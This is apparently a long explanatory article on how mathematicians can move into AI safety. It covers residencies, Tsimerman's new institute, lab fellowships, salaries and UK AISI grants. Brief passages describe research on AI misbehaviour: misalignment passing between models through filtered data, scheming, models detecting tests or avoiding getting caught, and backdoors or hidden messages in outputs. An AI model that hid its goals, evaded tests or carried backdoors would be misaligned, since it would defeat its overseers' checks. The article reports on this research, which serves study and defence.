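PIBBSS ran its residency with Iliad, an organisation that promotes mathematical research on alignment. Residents worked with a mentor at LISA, the London office where ARENA takes place, and had to produce a research proposal by the end. PIBBSS and Iliad then wanted them to raise another 6 to 24 months of funding for a new research group or some other project. Iliad offered to help with applications to funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK's AI Security Institute.

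The organisers suggested 35 directions and marked 20 as relatively well developed. A topologist could use Morse theory to study how networks train. This theory relates the shape of a space to the peaks, valleys and passes of a function on it. Someone who knows voting theory could work on how an AI system should combine the preferences of many people.

Of these programmes, the residency addressed the shortage of supervisors most directly, because a resident who starts a research group has to supervise it. Its success would also be easy to measure by counting the new groups. The residency ended in February 2026, but there are no public figures on how many residents raised the money.

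Six weeks may have been too little time for a newcomer to agent foundations to prepare a proposal, since by Dovetail's estimate they would only just have learned the background by then. Residents built on their earlier research, which must have helped. A probabilist who moves to training dynamics, for example, already knows much of the mathematics.

### Six weeks in Sydney

The organisers of the Sydney focus period, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson, thought many mathematicians wanted to contribute to AI safety but had no clear way in. Their main aim was to work out guiding questions with people close to AI development.

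Speakers at these programmes included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, on interpretability and Shafi Goldwasser on using cryptographic methods to verify the outputs of language models. Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of agents, gave seven talks. Ronan Hitchcock discussed why the usual way of estimating the learning coefficient seems to work even in very large networks, which existing theory does not explain.

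In the second week, Edmund Lau took questions about how the field looks from the UK's AI Security Institute. A session on making sense of the various alignment agendas came on 8 December, four days before the end, which was later than most newcomers would have wanted.

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute has put some of the lectures on YouTube. Its page about the focus period lists the talks, but not the guiding questions the organisers hoped to find or what the participants did afterwards. Knowing about their later careers would be useful, because a new institute in California is about to try something similar with professors for a whole semester.

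### Jacob Tsimerman changes subject

Jacob Tsimerman, the new institute's scientific director, has always liked to solve hard problems before anyone else. In a July 2026 Quanta Magazine profile, *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, he says that in the middle of mathematical research "you just want to win". As a teenager he practised competition problems for five hours a day, and at 16 he got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

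His best-known work is on the André–Oort conjecture. Very roughly, the conjecture is that if many points with special arithmetic properties lie in the same region of a geometric space, there is a geometric reason for it. Tsimerman began working on it as a graduate student and completed the proof in 2021 with Jonathan Pila and Ananth Shankar. Along the way, he used some of the same tools in Hodge theory, where he, Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe proved a conjecture from the 1970s. He looks for areas where tools he already knows would be useful but haven't yet been used.

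This is also the best argument for sending mathematicians into AI safety. But Tsimerman had Bakker, a friend from graduate school who worked more on the geometric side. A mathematician who tries the same thing with neural networks will need a collaborator who understands them.

Tsimerman had followed AI with growing concern for about a decade, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. In 2025 he co-wrote the paper *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which describes ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all people, some through human use or misuse of AI and others through AI systems escaping human control.

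By July 2026 he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students, because a conventional research project might prepare them for a career that would no longer exist. He also spent less time on ordinary mathematics, and was organising events, instead of the usual conferences, to prepare mathematicians for the changes ahead.

That month he won the Fields Medal, and at a press conference afterwards he announced that he was going to OpenAI to work on safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports his view that the best place for him to work on AI safety is inside a machine-learning lab. Many people in the field disagree about that. Soon after, he welcomed an open letter in which employees of frontier AI companies called for the United States to develop ways to pause or slow AI development.

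Six weeks later he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded.

Reports differ on whether he has left the University of Toronto. BetaKit wrote in July that he was leaving, but Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, says that he took a leave of absence, and Be Giant still called him a Toronto professor two days later. He is probably a professor on leave.

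His position at OpenAI is less clear. Hemmadi gives that job as the reason for his leave, but neither September article mentions whether he would keep it while directing MAISI, which has no affiliation with any company. MAISI should disclose this before its first semester, since some of the professors may want to study OpenAI's models or criticise its safety plans.

### A semester for 30 professors

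MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the engineers and researchers who develop the most advanced models. Coefficient Giving has provided an initial $10 million. The first full semester starts in January 2027.

The visitors' days will be similar to those in a mathematics department, with working groups, guest lectures, and seminars, some for learning and some for presenting research. MAISI will also work with other AI safety organisations, many of which are nearby. Tsimerman wants the visitors to learn the existing theories quickly so that they don't reinvent them.

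According to Hemmadi, the institute will look for "precise, robust, and reusable methods" of quantifying AI's risks, which should help people find ways to reduce them. Tsimerman is interested in how to extract from the numbers inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. He also hopes for proofs that complex systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) argues publicly that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's foundations precisely and rigorously.

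He talks mostly about finding new ideas. But the mathematicians themselves may matter more to the field than anything they prove in the first few months, because professors who learn enough about AI safety could soon ease the shortage of supervisors.

Teaching the professors takes up the time of experienced safety researchers, whom the field also needs as supervisors. Suppose five of these researchers spend the semester at MAISI instead of supervising three juniors each. The field loses 15 supervised places for that semester. If ten of the 30 professors later supervise three juniors each, they provide 30 places every semester and make up the loss within one semester. If only one professor does so, it takes five semesters.

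If the whole $10 million grant went on one semester with 30 professors, each place would cost about $333,000, nearly eight times the stipend and compute budget of a MATS fellow. If that semester produced ten new supervisors, the cost would be $1 million per supervisor, and if it produced only one, $10 million. These are upper limits, because the grant may also pay for later semesters. Unlike fellows, professors return to universities that continue to pay their salaries and often support their doctoral students, so the field gains supervision without having to fund a new post.

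### Professors who go home to their old problems

MAISI could run an excellent semester and still change very little. The professors might write some interesting notes in the Bay Area, then return to departments that expect them to teach the same courses and publish in the same journals. MAISI needs its participants to change subjects, while research semesters at mathematics institutes usually bring together people who will continue in the same one.

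A semester may also be too short. When Tsimerman started graduate school at Princeton, he spent eight months reading before his adviser, Peter Sarnak, gave him a problem. After he solved it, Sarnak gave him a series of very hard ones. Tsimerman would work on a problem for a few months and report that he had got nowhere, and Sarnak would say "Great" and hand him another. Sarnak thinks people learn where the difficulties lie mainly by failing. Professors won't need to relearn how to do research, but they may need to fail at a few safety problems before they can tell which ones a student should try, and a semester would give them time to fail at one or two.

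Tsimerman says that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are extremely comfortable working when they don't know the answers. They are, but most of them are used to knowing the question, and in AI safety they may have to decide what "safe" or "unintended" should mean before they can prove anything. The professors could easily respond by choosing the problems most like their old ones, and the resulting theorems might not be useful to anyone building AI systems.

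Tsimerman's own forecast is another reason for doubt. If he is right that AI will surpass mathematicians by the middle of 2028, the professors who arrive in January 2027 will be better than AI at proving theorems for only about 18 more months. After that, they will have to contribute by choosing questions and supervising people. Yet Tsimerman no longer takes graduate students. He told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't know what to do with a mathematics student who is "not very AI motivated". That does not rule out students who want to work on AI safety, but they will need jobs, and most employers in the field want people who can run experiments. A professor who learns only the theory at MAISI may not be able to teach them how to run experiments.

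MAISI also asks its visitors to work differently from most successful mathematicians. When necessary, it will skip peer review and publish lecture notes or blog posts to save time. Tsimerman says that the institute isn't interested in credit and "would be thrilled to be scooped". He spent the two years before his Fields Medal choosing projects that would impress the people who award prizes, but he no longer needs the credit. A tenured professor probably doesn't need it either, but an assistant professor who returns with blog posts and no papers may have trouble getting tenure, unless departments follow the Harvard summit's advice and give credit for other kinds of work.

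Without peer review, the professors could miss flaws in their definitions of safety. A computer can check their proofs, but it can't judge whether a definition leaves out something important. Thirty mathematicians in one building could agree with each other too quickly, so they need critics who don't share their assumptions, including engineers who have seen a model do something the definition didn't rule out.

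The timing may also have limited who could come. Tsimerman announced the institute in September for a semester beginning in January, and many professors have to arrange leave much further ahead. The first group may therefore include more people who had already planned a sabbatical or whose departments were unusually helpful. Some of the most suitable professors may have to wait for a later semester.

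A few visitors will probably join frontier labs rather than return to their home institutions, because the labs are recruiting mathematicians and the institute will introduce visitors to lab researchers. If a professor leaves for a lab's safety team, the field gains a researcher but may lose the students that professor would have supervised.

### Evidence that would show it worked

MAISI has no results yet, and it would be easy to measure the wrong outcomes. Enthusiastic survey answers on the last day would prove little, as ARENA's surveys show. The number of notes and blog posts would prove even less, because AI tools make them quick to produce.

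At the end of 2027 MAISI could ask each professor from the first semester three questions:

- How much of your research time do you now spend on AI safety?
- How many students or postdocs do you supervise on it?
- Has anyone outside MAISI used your results?

The answers about supervision matter most to the field. MAISI should also ask whether the juniors go on to do good work, though finding out will take several years.

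MAISI could estimate its effect by comparing the professors who attend with those who were accepted but couldn't get leave in time. Suppose it accepts 60 people, of whom 30 come in January 2027 and 30 have to wait until January 2028. Just before the second group arrives, 12 of the first group are spending at least half their research time on AI safety, compared with six of those still waiting. MAISI could then say that it had probably added about six people to the field, even though 12 of its alumni were working in it. With groups of 30, a difference this size could be chance, so MAISI would need to repeat the comparison with later semesters. The two groups might also differ from the start, since people who can get leave at short notice may have more freedom to change subject.

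If $10 million added six people to the field, each would have cost up to $1.7 million. That would be a poor return if they only wrote papers, but perhaps a good one if each trained several researchers over the next decade. If Tsimerman is right about how fast AI is improving, though, the field may not have a decade, and the first professors will need to start supervising almost as soon as they get home.

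## Companies, nonprofits and universities that employ the recruits

Mathematicians who want to stay in AI safety after a fellowship can apply to a frontier lab, an independent research group or a university. The labs mostly want people who can run experiments on large models. A few independent groups hire people to prove theorems. Universities give researchers the most freedom to choose their own problems, but usually pay less.

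### Safety teams at frontier labs

OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* role involves designing and running experiments that help models do what users intend, judge how likely they are to be right, and admit their mistakes. Much of the work uses reinforcement learning, and OpenAI can build successful methods into its most advanced models. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, a job site, describes the post as one for experienced machine-learning researchers, so a geometer with a new doctorate and a little Python experience would be a weak candidate.

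Other safety jobs at the labs need even less research mathematics. In mid-November 2026, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* page also listed openings at Google DeepMind for a security engineer and for a research engineer working on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Anthropic was hiring a senior software engineer to evaluate its safeguards. Mathematicians who took these jobs would in effect be moving into engineering as well as into AI safety.

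### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic also runs a fellowship, which lets it see how people do research before it offers them a job. Fellows work full-time for four months and aim to publish their results. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor. Research areas include scalable oversight, interpretability, security and model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should respect.

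Anthropic advertised a stipend of $4,615 a week in its economics and policy track for the cohort that starts in January 2027. The rate for the May and July 2026 cohorts was $3,850 (Anthropic). The new rate comes to about $80,000 over four months and is nearly three times what MATS pays per week. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them, so they need their own permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

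Applicants to the Anthropic fellowship go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. They don't need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning. The main technical requirement is strong Python skills, according to USC Viterbi's careers notice *Apply Today* (2026). The notice lists five tracks: AI safety, AI security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and machine-learning systems and performance. Applicants who care mainly about safety have reason to look closely at the last two, because better reinforcement learning and faster systems can also make AI more capable.

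More than 200 people have taken part in the fellowship since early 2025, and over 65 per cent of them have published work from it (Anthropic). In one earlier cohort, over 80 per cent produced papers. The overall figure may be lower because recent fellows are still writing their papers, or because results have weakened as the programme has grown.

Over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. If nearly all of the 200 fellows belong to past cohorts, that is about 70 people, a large number for a field this small. Anthropic says it has supported many more to work on safety elsewhere, but it gives no figure and doesn't estimate how many of its recruits it would have hired without the fellowship.

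At the January rates, each fellow costs about $140,000 in stipend and computing. If 35 per cent join, Anthropic spends about $400,000 per recruit, not counting the mentors' time. It also gets the fellows' research and avoids some bad hires. Employers told MATS that even three months was too short to recognise an independent researcher, so a fourth month may be worth paying for.

The programme suits theorists only if they are willing to do experiments. Anthropic says mathematicians have done well in it, but the research questions are empirical. Mathematics can still help explain the results, as one of the fellows' best-known projects shows.

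In that project, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers picked up the same preference, even after researchers had rigorously filtered the data. Misalignment spread in the same way. The effect, which the fellows called subliminal learning, appeared only when both models had started as copies of the same model.

A short calculation suggests why the shared start matters. Suppose training the teacher to favour owls changed its weights by a small vector v, while the student still has the original weights. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to bring its output closer to the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJv. The inner product of that direction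 with v is |Jv|², which is never negative. So the student's weights move towards the teacher's, or at worst at right angles to v, even when the input has nothing to do with owls. If the models start from different weights, v is no longer small and the argument fails.

A mathematician could find this argument in an afternoon. But somebody first had to train the models and notice the owls.

### Independent groups

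The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mentors MATS fellows and also hires its own researchers. It wants a strong background in a theoretical subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science, and treats machine learning experience as a bonus. Its vice-president for research, Jacob Hilton, has a doctorate in set theory (MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*).

Most of ARC's staff began as visiting researchers. ARC offers these visits all year round, and they usually last ten weeks, so an academic could try the work over a summer without resigning. ARC sometimes hires people directly into permanent posts, but its standard for doing so is much higher.

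ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, returned as executive director in the summer of 2026 and expected it to grow rapidly. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, so recruits may see their employer abandon its main idea within a year.

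Resolution, a larger organization, launched in 2026 with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. By August it had merged with Timaeus and had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch.

Before the merger, Timaeus (2026) advertised for a theorist with a graduate degree, preferably a doctorate, in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. Applicants had to be comfortable proving theorems and able to connect them to experimentally testable predictions. Programming skill helped but was not required. Timaeus also valued experience supervising graduate students, because checking an AI assistant's work requires similar skills. Timaeus was launching a scheme for tenured faculty to contribute while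 keeping their university posts.

Another Resolution team has a less obvious opening, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, which is open to people with a doctorate in mathematics or certain other subjects, or a record of rigorous research. The team wants to define honesty, harm and deference for AI systems precisely enough to guide training and experiments, so the post might suit a mathematician who prefers definitions to proofs. Applicants send a CV and a letter of up to 500 words, then have an interview, a paid work test and a final conversation.

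When it launched, Resolution said it did not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. It admitted that this could reduce their opportunities, and that hiring experienced researchers might make it harder for others to found new organisations. Its agent foundations team also wants experienced people first, but Gillen says it will take interns and junior researchers later.

METR and Apollo Research do more practical work. An older METR advertisement for research scientists lists cybersecurity, knowledge of fraud and experience running many AI agents at once as useful extras. In November 2026 Apollo was looking for a scientist or engineer to study scheming, in which an AI system hides what it is trying to do. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, starts with small investigations in many areas and expands only the most promising, according to *Research Scientist*. Someone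 who isn't yet sure what to work on might learn a lot there.

Few job titles in the field mention mathematics. In September, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist (Philosophy)* page listed one that did, "Mathematical Scientist" at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

### Too many applicants for one team

A mathematician leaving a postdoctoral post for AI safety wrote in a reply to *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* that Resolution's learning-theory team had stopped taking applications because it had too many. Resolution was reportedly using its hiring managers' time on less developed teams instead.

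Outsiders can't easily tell whether Resolution's learning theory team is hiring. Simplify's job-site page *Resolution* showed five openings in November and included learning theory among the organisation's programmes, but did not specify whether that team had a vacancy. Applicants should ask before spending a weekend on a proposal about learning coefficients. ARC was in a similar position when it paused hiring in January 2024, expecting to reopen in the second half of that year.

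The pause seems odd given Resolution's funding. Its grant from Coefficient Giving consists of $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends partly on its success in hiring, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution therefore had money to hire and could lose some by hiring too slowly, but one of its teams had more applicants than it had the capacity to assess.

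A mathematician's easiest response is to apply to another team. A probabilist who has read only about singular learning theory may be better suited to game theory or complexity theory, both of which are on Resolution's list of interests.

### University posts

Brown University's mathematics department unexpectedly opened a postdoctoral position on mathematics and AI in March 2026, with about two weeks to apply. A friend of one of its professors posted *Brown math department postdoctoral position* on a forum, hoping to find academics who cared about safety. Applicants needed a doctorate in mathematics. The department confirmed that any research involving both mathematics and AI would qualify, although the advertisement seemed to be about using AI to do mathematics.

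This post is typical of university jobs in AI safety. A safety researcher could have used it to do safety research, although the department did not set out to hire one. Anyone who relied on lists of AI safety jobs could easily have missed it.

Other universities have explicitly advertised for safety work. *Job Opening*, from Wharton at the University of Pennsylvania, advertises a postdoctoral position in the mathematical foundations of AI. The researcher would develop methods for making language models satisfy safety constraints, and these methods should have provable properties as well as good experimental results. The job was due to start in July 2026 and last a year, renewable only if funding was available. Carnegie Mellon University's *Postdoctoral Research Opportunity on AI Safety* advertised a two-year position with a deadline in November 2025.

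These deadlines have passed, but universities may well advertise similar posts for 2027. A short contract is a drawback for someone who has just spent years on short contracts. But a postdoctoral researcher at Penn mainly develops their own research programme, which few junior employees of a lab can do. They can also apply for ordinary mathematics jobs afterwards if AI safety doesn't suit them.

University researchers have much less computing power. Huxiu's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says that one large frontier experiment costs tens of millions of dollars, while academic institutions typically have hundreds of thousands to a few million dollars a year for computing. Theorists used to avoid this problem because they needed little more than a blackboard, but those who want to work as Resolution does now face it too, because its AI agents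 are expensive to run.

### What the jobs pay

The table gives advertised annual pay before benefits. The figures for OpenAI and ARC come from the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, the university figure from UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026), and the others from the employers' own advertisements.

| Employer | Post | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment researcher | $250,000 to $445,000, plus shares |
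| Resolution | Research scientist in Berkeley | $236,000 to $930,000 |
| ARC | Researcher | $150,000 to $400,000 |
| METR | Research scientist, older advertisement | $158,000 to $365,000 |
| Timaeus | Research staff, before the merger | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| FAR.AI | Research scientist | $120,000 to $190,000 |
| UC Berkeley | Assistant research scientist in AI safety | $124,200 to $156,000 |

Resolution now pays its most junior scientists in Berkeley more than Timaeus offered anyone a few months earlier. It says it can't match the value of shares in a frontier lab, but its salaries alone are competitive. People who work remotely earn much less. An engineer at the lowest level earns $141,000 remotely and $236,000 in Berkeley.

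At these salaries, a million dollars a year in donations pays for four junior scientists at Resolution or about seven researchers at UC Berkeley, ignoring overheads. High pay may be necessary to keep people from joining the labs, but it also makes it harder for small nonprofits and universities to keep their staff.

### The dispute over joining a lab

The mathematician who wrote *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* in July 2026 would be glad if colleagues took up alignment research, but mainly wants them to stay out of frontier labs. The author thinks it would be much easier to talk people out of lab jobs than to retrain them. The author also complained that the labs' recruits had barely considered existential risk, and has already persuaded about 20 friends, colleagues and students to take it seriously.

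Some people who leave universities for AI companies don't claim to work on safety. Huxiu gives the example of Ken Ono, a number theorist who gave up a chair at the University of Virginia to join Axiom, the company that formalised the algebraic geometry reference work. The arguments for joining a lab's safety team don't apply to jobs like this.

Jacob Tsimerman takes the risks of AI seriously, but he still thinks a machine-learning lab is the best place to work on safety (BetaKit). He wants to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to evaluate AI's progress and understand its decisions (Cohen, 2026, *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*).

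Tsimerman had also seen what the labs' models could do. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he was one of nine mathematicians who checked the argument. Huxiu reports that he had once tried the same idea himself and given up because it was taking too long.

The best evidence for his view is that labs use their safety researchers' work. An Anthropic fellow developed a way to respond to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Given only a handful of example attacks, the method could block whole classes of them. Anthropic made it a key part of the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3. A university researcher could have published the same method and waited years for a company to adopt it, if any did.

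Even Resolution, which chose to stay independent, accepts that some problems are best tackled inside the labs. It says joining a lab would have removed its difficulties with securing its work, getting access to models and seeing how companies train them. Anthropic's fellows don't get all of these advantages, because they mostly use open models and public services. A permanent job is the better route for applicants who want inside access.

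The critics mainly argue that safety staff can speed up the technology they worry about. Suppose a researcher makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably. The agent has fewer accidents, so customers trust it with longer and riskier tasks, and the company spends the extra revenue on training a more powerful model. One person in the July discussion thinks mathematicians are especially likely to overlook this danger. In mathematics, a failed attempt hardly ever makes a problem worse, so they are used to assuming more work can only help.

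Defenders of the labs can reply that the company would have hired someone else. That is often true, but if the other researcher would have done the same work, the one who took the job also added little to safety, which weakens the defenders' case just as much. Someone as unusual as Tsimerman may make a large difference, for better or worse.

Independent groups also risk advancing AI capabilities. Resolution, for example, wants to automate alignment research, and a system that does this well may also be good at research on making AI more capable. Gillen worried about this before joining. His best guess is that Resolution will only use models' existing abilities, but he insists that by joining, his team isn't endorsing everything else Resolution does.

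Critics also say that safety teams lend the companies credibility. When a Fields medallist who is frightened of AI joins OpenAI, politicians may conclude that the company has the problem under control, whether or not anyone there takes his advice. Safety staff can counter that impression, as employees of several labs did when they called for ways to pause or slow AI development. But signing a letter about the whole industry is easier than warning the public about your own employer's next model, especially if you own shares in the company. Resolution gives "we might need to yell" as its first reason for independence.

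Views on whether to work at an AI lab depend a good deal on which danger worries people most. For those worried about criminals misusing AI, a lab is a sensible place to work, because it decides which safeguards its models have. The case is less clear for those worried about AI systems escaping human control. Christiano fears that training models against bad behaviour may teach them only to avoid getting caught. A safety team could then make a model look better without making it safer, and the company might release it sooner. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He still thinks many people should keep working on those methods, and he continues to advise AI developers himself.

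Theorists have a more practical reason to hesitate about joining a lab. Resolution believes that safety research at the labs has narrowed to a few approaches, most of them purely experimental. People who join after being promised that they may do something different can find that urgent work on the next model takes up their time. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems will probably get more done at ARC or Resolution, while one who has become good at experiments has a stronger reason to choose a lab.

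Before joining a company, a candidate could ask its safety team when the team last delayed a release, whether members can publish results that embarrass the company, and how many have moved to making models more capable. A candidate who gets no answers could consider a ten-week visit to ARC instead, since it is much easier to leave than a job at the company.

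## Government institutes, public funders and policy posts

Governments also employ safety researchers and fund research at universities and nonprofits. The best-known government employer is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

AISI tests leading AI models, often before companies release them, and tells ministers and allied governments what it finds. It also researches how to make models safer. Its teams study how much AI helps with cyberattacks, whether models could copy themselves or manipulate people, and how to keep control of a model that is somewhat misaligned. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan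 for AI* (2026).

AISI advises but doesn't regulate, so working there doesn't give someone the power to stop a dangerous release. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would get binding regulatory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). AISI also depends on companies to let it test their models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

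### Theorists and experimenters at AISI

Pure mathematicians would probably fit best on AISI's alignment team, which included complexity theorists in 2025. Simon Marshall, a current member, did a few AI safety projects while writing a doctoral thesis on quantum computing at Leiden. Marshall now works mostly on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue and a person decides which is right.

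Adding up a long list of numbers shows why debate might work. Suppose one system claims a total for 1,024 numbers. The judge makes it give a total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of the half totals is also wrong. The opposing system points to a wrong half, and the judge has that half split in the same way. After ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge looks it up. The judge has done ten small additions instead of more than a thousand.

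This works because the opponent can always tell which half is wrong. But in a long argument that a new drug is safe, the mistake might be in any of thousands of steps, and perhaps neither system could find it. Researchers therefore need complexity theory to work out which kinds of argument debate can handle.

Most other technical posts require experimental work. In June 2026 AISI was hiring for its Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. According to AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, scientists needed hands-on research experience with language models and the ability to write machine-learning code. Training through MATS or a similar programme was a useful extra. A topologist straight out of a doctorate would have had little chance, but might have been a good candidate after a MATS fellowship on interpretability.

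Theorists also have reason to check who leads the alignment work now. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, recruited many of the theorists AISI worked with, but AISI's *Careers* now lists him as a former chief scientist. His successors may be just as interested in theorems, but applicants can't assume that.

### Pay, visas and security clearance

AISI's technical salaries run from £65,000 to £145,000, and it expected to pay most recruits to the Model Transparency team £85,000 to £95,000. AISI also pays 28.97 per cent of base salary into employees' pensions. For most Model Transparency recruits, base salary is about half of the total, so the contribution would be worth about £13,700 a year on the August 2026 pay scales.

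At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's highest salary is about $190,000, while OpenAI's advertised range for alignment researchers starts at $250,000, excluding shares. Other British institutes pay much less than AISI. In summer 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, was recruiting for its defence and security programme. One fixed-term post there paid £45,505 to £51,241, and a more senior one paid £54,612 to £58,482.

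Applicants for AISI's technical posts send a CV and a short statement, then do one or two skills tests and two to four interviews, the last usually with senior leaders. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for these posts and sponsor their visas. Applicants for non-technical posts need Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or another status that meets the civil service's nationality requirements.

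Security clearance is a bigger obstacle for foreigners. Some posts don't require it, but AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, advertised in August 2026, required Developed Vetting, the highest of the usual levels, which typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. The post also required a lower level called Security Clearance. The advertisement said five years' residence was normal for this level, although AISI's general guidance is two or more. A mathematician who moved from Chicago to London last year could get a visa to work on the Model Transparency team, but probably not the clearance for the Chem-Bio post.

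The Alan Turing Institute has similar restrictions. For one of its security posts, it asked applicants to give their current nationality and their nationality at birth, and to confirm how long they had lived in the UK.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, a large sum for alignment at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

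The organisers particularly wanted people who had never worked on AI safety. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, told users of a forum for the proof language Lean that the fund and its conference were meant to bring in more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics, software verification and the algebraic geometry behind singular learning theory. AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* covers 11 areas that AISI thought the field underrated, including information theory and cryptography, game theory, probability, and learning theory.

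Some of the questions are precise enough for a mathematician to start on immediately. In a newer form of debate, one system breaks a question into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Researchers have proved that a good enough estimator exists, but their proof uses an algorithm that takes exponential time. AISI suspects in *Computational Complexity Theory* that nothing faster is possible in general, and invites readers to prove this or find a counterexample. It also asks for natural assumptions under which a fast algorithm would exist.

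Other questions are about backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. A company might test a model thoroughly without ever typing the trigger. AISI wants to know when anyone can defend against a backdoor without first learning everything the model does. Its *Information Theory and Cryptography* includes cryptographic questions about whether models can hide information in their outputs and when a backdoor is discoverable at all. Even a proof that some kind of backdoor is undetectable would be useful, because a government would know not to rely on a test for it.

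AISI received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and assigned each team a researcher to help improve its plan. A separate panel assessed the final proposals. AISI announced 60 awards in February 2026. By then, new donors had brought the fund to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project, though individual grants could range from £50,000 to £1 million.

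One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to calculate the chance that an agent will learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin". Another went to a group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, which is studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including the effects of making a system forget things, which can't be done reliably with people. Canada's AI Safety Institute research programme paid for two projects at the Alberta institute Amii (2026).

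AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out the conditions for Alignment Project grants, which could pay salaries. Applicants could be of any nationality, but the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host institution for the whole project, so most doctoral students could only be collaborators. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI would usually find an organisation to manage their grant. Career changers without evidence of successful work were unlikely to get funding. The agreement ended if the lead applicant moved to another university, which is awkward for a postdoc on a short contract.

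These numbers are relevant to the claim that the field has more money than people. Hundreds of researchers were willing to work on alignment if paid, but AISI rejected about seven in eight at the first stage, partly on grounds of relevance and feasibility. The 41 shortlisted proposals that got no funding are more informative, because AISI had thought each of them worth several weeks of help, though some probably had flaws that only the final panel noticed. Funding them all at the average rate would have cost about £18 million.

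The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer of 2026, but it did not open. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed. AISI tests models from some of these companies, which creates a conflict of interest. The conflict is limited because the money goes to outside researchers rather than to AISI's testers, and because several governments and philanthropists also contribute. It would be more serious if the fund depended on one company for its next round.

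### ARIA and public money without a government job

Mathematicians can also get British public funding without joining the civil service. The research funder ARIA has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. Outside the programme, it funds 15 smaller projects, called opportunity seeds, in the area that Dalrymple outlined, each with a budget of up to £500,000.

Daniel Murfet, who co-organised the Sydney focus period, has a seed at Timaeus to apply singular learning theory to AI agents. Vanessa Kosoy and Dovetail also have seeds for their work on agents. Other seeds support researchers at Oxford, Edinburgh, Manchester and Birmingham, on subjects such as verifying AI safety at the hardware level.

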